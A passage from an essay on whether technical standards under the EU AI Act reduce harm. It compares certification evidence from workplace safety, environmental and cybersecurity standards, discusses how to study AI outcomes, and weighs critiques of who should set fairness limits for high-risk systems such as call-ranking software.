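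Some results are less favourable. Of three certified companies in Iran, only one became safer after certification. Among South Korea's 100 largest construction companies, the accident rate fell by 67 per cent between 2006 and 2011 under a similar system, but the fatal accident rate fell by only 10.3 per cent. Companies can leave a sprained ankle out of the records more easily than a death, so part of the 67 per cent drop may reflect worse reporting.

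The evidence on ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, is mixed. In 2005 Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash analysed more than 3,000 US facilities and found that certified ones reduced their air pollution more than others, after allowing for their earlier records. In 2012 Allen Blackman studied data on more than 80,000 facilities in Mexico and found no such benefit. Plants that regulators had recently fined were more likely to get certified, but regulators then fined them as often as they fined similar plants without a certificate.

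Data breaches are harder to study, because a firm that monitors its systems well discovers more of them. If ISO/IEC 27001 makes firms read their logs, known breaches could increase while actual ones decrease. Insurance claims avoid part of this problem. The UK government has reported that organisations with Cyber Essentials, a certificate for five basic technical protections, make 92 per cent fewer claims on their cyber insurance. But that is a simple comparison of firms with and without the certificate, so the difference may be mostly because careful firms are more likely to apply for one.

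### What carries over to AI

The results on workplace injuries are encouraging for AI because the method doesn't depend on the type of hazard. Someone must look for problems and record whether the firm fixed them, which helps with a wrongly ranked call as much as with a slippery floor.

However, an outside certifier had audited the workplaces in the US studies, while most providers of Annex III systems will assess themselves. The studies are therefore better evidence for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates than for a firm's own declaration of conformity. Employers also know who got hurt and pay for it through absences and insurance, but the example firm may never hear of a caller who waited too long. Pollution is a closer comparison because it also harms outsiders, and the evidence there is weaker. AI products also change faster than most workplaces, since a supplier can change a language model overnight.

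Even if a standard reduced harm from AI by 20 per cent, researchers would struggle to detect it. Suppose that, without the standard, three people come to serious harm per 10,000 urgent calls ranked by AI software. A study would need about 1.2 million urgent calls in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the reduction at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Detecting a fall in the share of calls misranked, from 1 to 0.8 per cent, would take only about 35,000 urgent calls per group. Both calculations assume that the calls are independent, but the same faults can affect all calls ranked by the same software. A study would therefore also need many suppliers, and a small market may not have enough.

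### Direct evidence on AI

It is too early to compare outcomes before and after adoption of the AI Act's standards, because the duties those standards support have not started to apply.

ISO/IEC 42001 has been available for three years, but it is hard to link certification to outcomes. A certificate covers an organisation or some of its services, and public databases of AI incidents rely largely on press reports, so they can't be used to work out how often certified products fail. New York City's mandatory bias audits have produced more data, but researchers have mainly learned how few employers published a report, not whether applicants were treated more fairly.

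The Act's starting dates could make a better study possible. Systems already on the market by December 2027 don't have to comply unless their design changes significantly, so researchers could test similar products released just before and just after that date on the same recorded calls. The comparison could still be biased, because suppliers with weak software have the most reason to release it before the deadline. Systems for public authorities would avoid this problem because all of them must comply by August 2030, so researchers could measure their error rates in 2028 and again two years later. Counting incident reports would be a poor substitute, because firms that monitor well report more incidents.

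### Process and outcome

Until such studies exist, the case for AI standards depends mostly on how they are supposed to work. For example, they spread known practice. A small firm that has never employed a safety engineer can learn from prEN 18228 to set its limits before it sees its results. But experienced firms may learn little this way, and a committee's compromise may turn average practice into the target. Standards should therefore help most at inexperienced or careless firms. Viswanathan and colleagues found that safer workplaces were more likely to get certified, which suggests that these firms are the least likely to volunteer. This is an argument for making the underlying duties compulsory, as the AI Act does.

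Standards also make firms keep records, which let an investigator find out what went wrong. But records prevent nothing if nobody reads them in time, as in the Medicare case, so a requirement to keep logs needs a deadline for examining them.

Standards help courts and buyers judge a firm, but a weak standard can protect a bad product because its maker can point to compliance. Judges can demand more than a standard requires, but a dispatch centre buying a product without its own AI specialist may not know that it should ask for more.

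The most common objection to management standards is that they check process rather than outcome. A firm can follow every required procedure and still sell software that misranks too many calls. Defenders answer that serious harm is rare and comes too late to guide a decision about a sale, whereas an auditor can check a process beforehand. This is a good reason to check processes but not to check only processes, since a firm can also measure error rates before a sale. The draft of EN 18286 partly addresses this by requiring test plans to include verifiable limits, though the provider chooses those limits.

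The European Commission seems to share the preference for outcomes. Its checklist for reviewing harmonised standards calls for reproducible tests and for requirements on a product's design and properties, not on a company's competence or resources. Yet the only standard it has cited for the AI Act mainly concerns the provider's organisation, as Article 17 does. The missing standards on accuracy and robustness will better show whether the Commission applies its checklist strictly.

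Standards also lag behind the technology. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and a list of attacks on language models can go out of date within months. But a duty to retest the product whenever the model changes will make sense for as long as firms use models. Committees could put such duties into standards and leave lists of attacks and test cases to guidance that they can update quickly.

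Finally, firms may aim at the certificate instead of at safety. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) cites breast implants that carried the CE mark but were seriously defective. Their French manufacturer, PIP, had filled many of them with industrial silicone and hidden this from the notified body that audited its quality system. Unannounced visits and tests of products bought on the open market would make such fraud harder. The average fall in injuries under OHSAS 18001 suggests that many certified firms do more than paperwork, though some may do only that.

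### Who should decide questions of fundamental rights

Some critics would object to AI standards even if they worked. Gornet and Maxwell argue that a technical committee can help measure effects on fundamental rights but should not decide which effects are acceptable. In their view, a regulator or judge has to decide whether somebody has suffered discrimination, because the answer depends on the circumstances. A standard that set a maximum level of unfairness would in effect permit discrimination up to that level, and companies could stop improving once they were "fair enough".

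Even choosing a measure can involve a moral decision. Suppose one system has an error rate of 1 per cent for four groups and 6 per cent for a fifth, while another has 2 per cent for all five. Both average 2 per cent, so a standard based on the average would rate them equally. Comparing the best and worst groups would reveal the difference, but Gornet and Maxwell note that small changes in the test can alter such measures a lot.

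Some measures also conflict with each other. COMPAS, software that US courts have used to predict reoffending, penalised African Americans according to one measure of fairness but passed another. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect predictor generally can't satisfy both, so whoever chooses the measure decides whom the errors will hurt.

Gornet and Maxwell would therefore limit standards to defining measures, describing good processes and making companies disclose comparable results. This would help buyers, but someone must still decide how much risk is acceptable. If the standard sets no limit, the provider sets its own, and a judge sees the case only after somebody has complained. The example firm can test a 1 per cent limit for a defined group of callers, so Gornet and Maxwell go too far when they call thresholds nearly impossible for AI because its behaviour depends so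 much on data and circumstances. It is harder to settle who has the authority to choose 1 per cent.

*Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (Berendt, Danos and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Berlin's Weizenbaum Institute, objects to combining private rule-making with self-assessment. It calls on the Commission to use its power under Article 43(6) to require outside assessment for all Annex III systems, followed by regular re-audits and a central register of the results. It also calls for people affected by the systems to take part in the audits.

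The paper's examples show that internal checks can miss or conceal harm, but its Workday example is weaker than it suggests. Outsiders exposed how Rotterdam's system for detecting welfare fraud disproportionately targeted people on low incomes. Workday sells software for screening job applicants, and a court had allowed an age discrimination claim against the company to proceed collectively but had not found that the software discriminated. Two of the paper's nine authors also work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company that could gain business from compulsory audits.

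Outside audits wouldn't settle the question of legitimacy either, because notified bodies are mostly private too. Gornet and Maxwell point out that accreditation shows a notified body's technical competence but not its expertise in fundamental rights. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, raised the same doubt about standards bodies in 2023, though it relied on limited public information and a few experts.

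The European Commission's main reply is that it controls the process, since it requests each standard and reviews the result before citing it. Berendt and colleagues are right that Parliament and the member states cannot veto the citation, but either can formally object afterwards. The Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

The Commission's review, which the European Ombudsman considers meaningful, can stop a committee from contradicting the law, but it is less suited to questions the law leaves open. The Commission acknowledges that it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. Under its checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices. prEN 18228 lets each provider set its own limit for acceptable risk, so the Commission will have to decide whether that choice is arbitrary or one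 that the Act is meant to allow.

In practice the Commission has more influence than these formal powers suggest. Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux* describes how it also steers the standards bodies through funding, negotiation and its officials' presence in meetings. The Commission normally has outside consultants assess finished standards, but it is assessing the AI standards itself. Hennessy and Mügge understand that officials have also intervened in working groups, including at the international AI committee, when drafts departed from the Act. They are cautious about this finding because their ten interviews were off the record and nobody else can check them.

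More public control could answer the complaint that private experts are making law, but Hennessy and Mügge warn that it may damage trust in the standards bodies. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC had a small group finish six delayed drafts before returning them to the regular working groups. If the Commission pushed for this, Hennessy and Mügge would consider it exceptional interference. Many of the European AI drafts build on ISO/IEC texts, but the Commission has less control over ISO and IEC than over CEN and CENELEC, and some ISO and IEC committees have refused to admit European trade unions and small-business representatives.

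A better division would let committees define how to measure an effect on rights while a public authority openly sets the limit. For the ranking software, a committee could specify how to measure errors for callers with speech impairments, and lawmakers could decide how far the error rate for these callers may exceed the rate for everyone else. Software that exceeded the limit would be unlawful. Meeting the limit should not count as proof of fairness, so a court could still find discrimination in an individual case, and companies couldn't use the limit as permission to stop improving.
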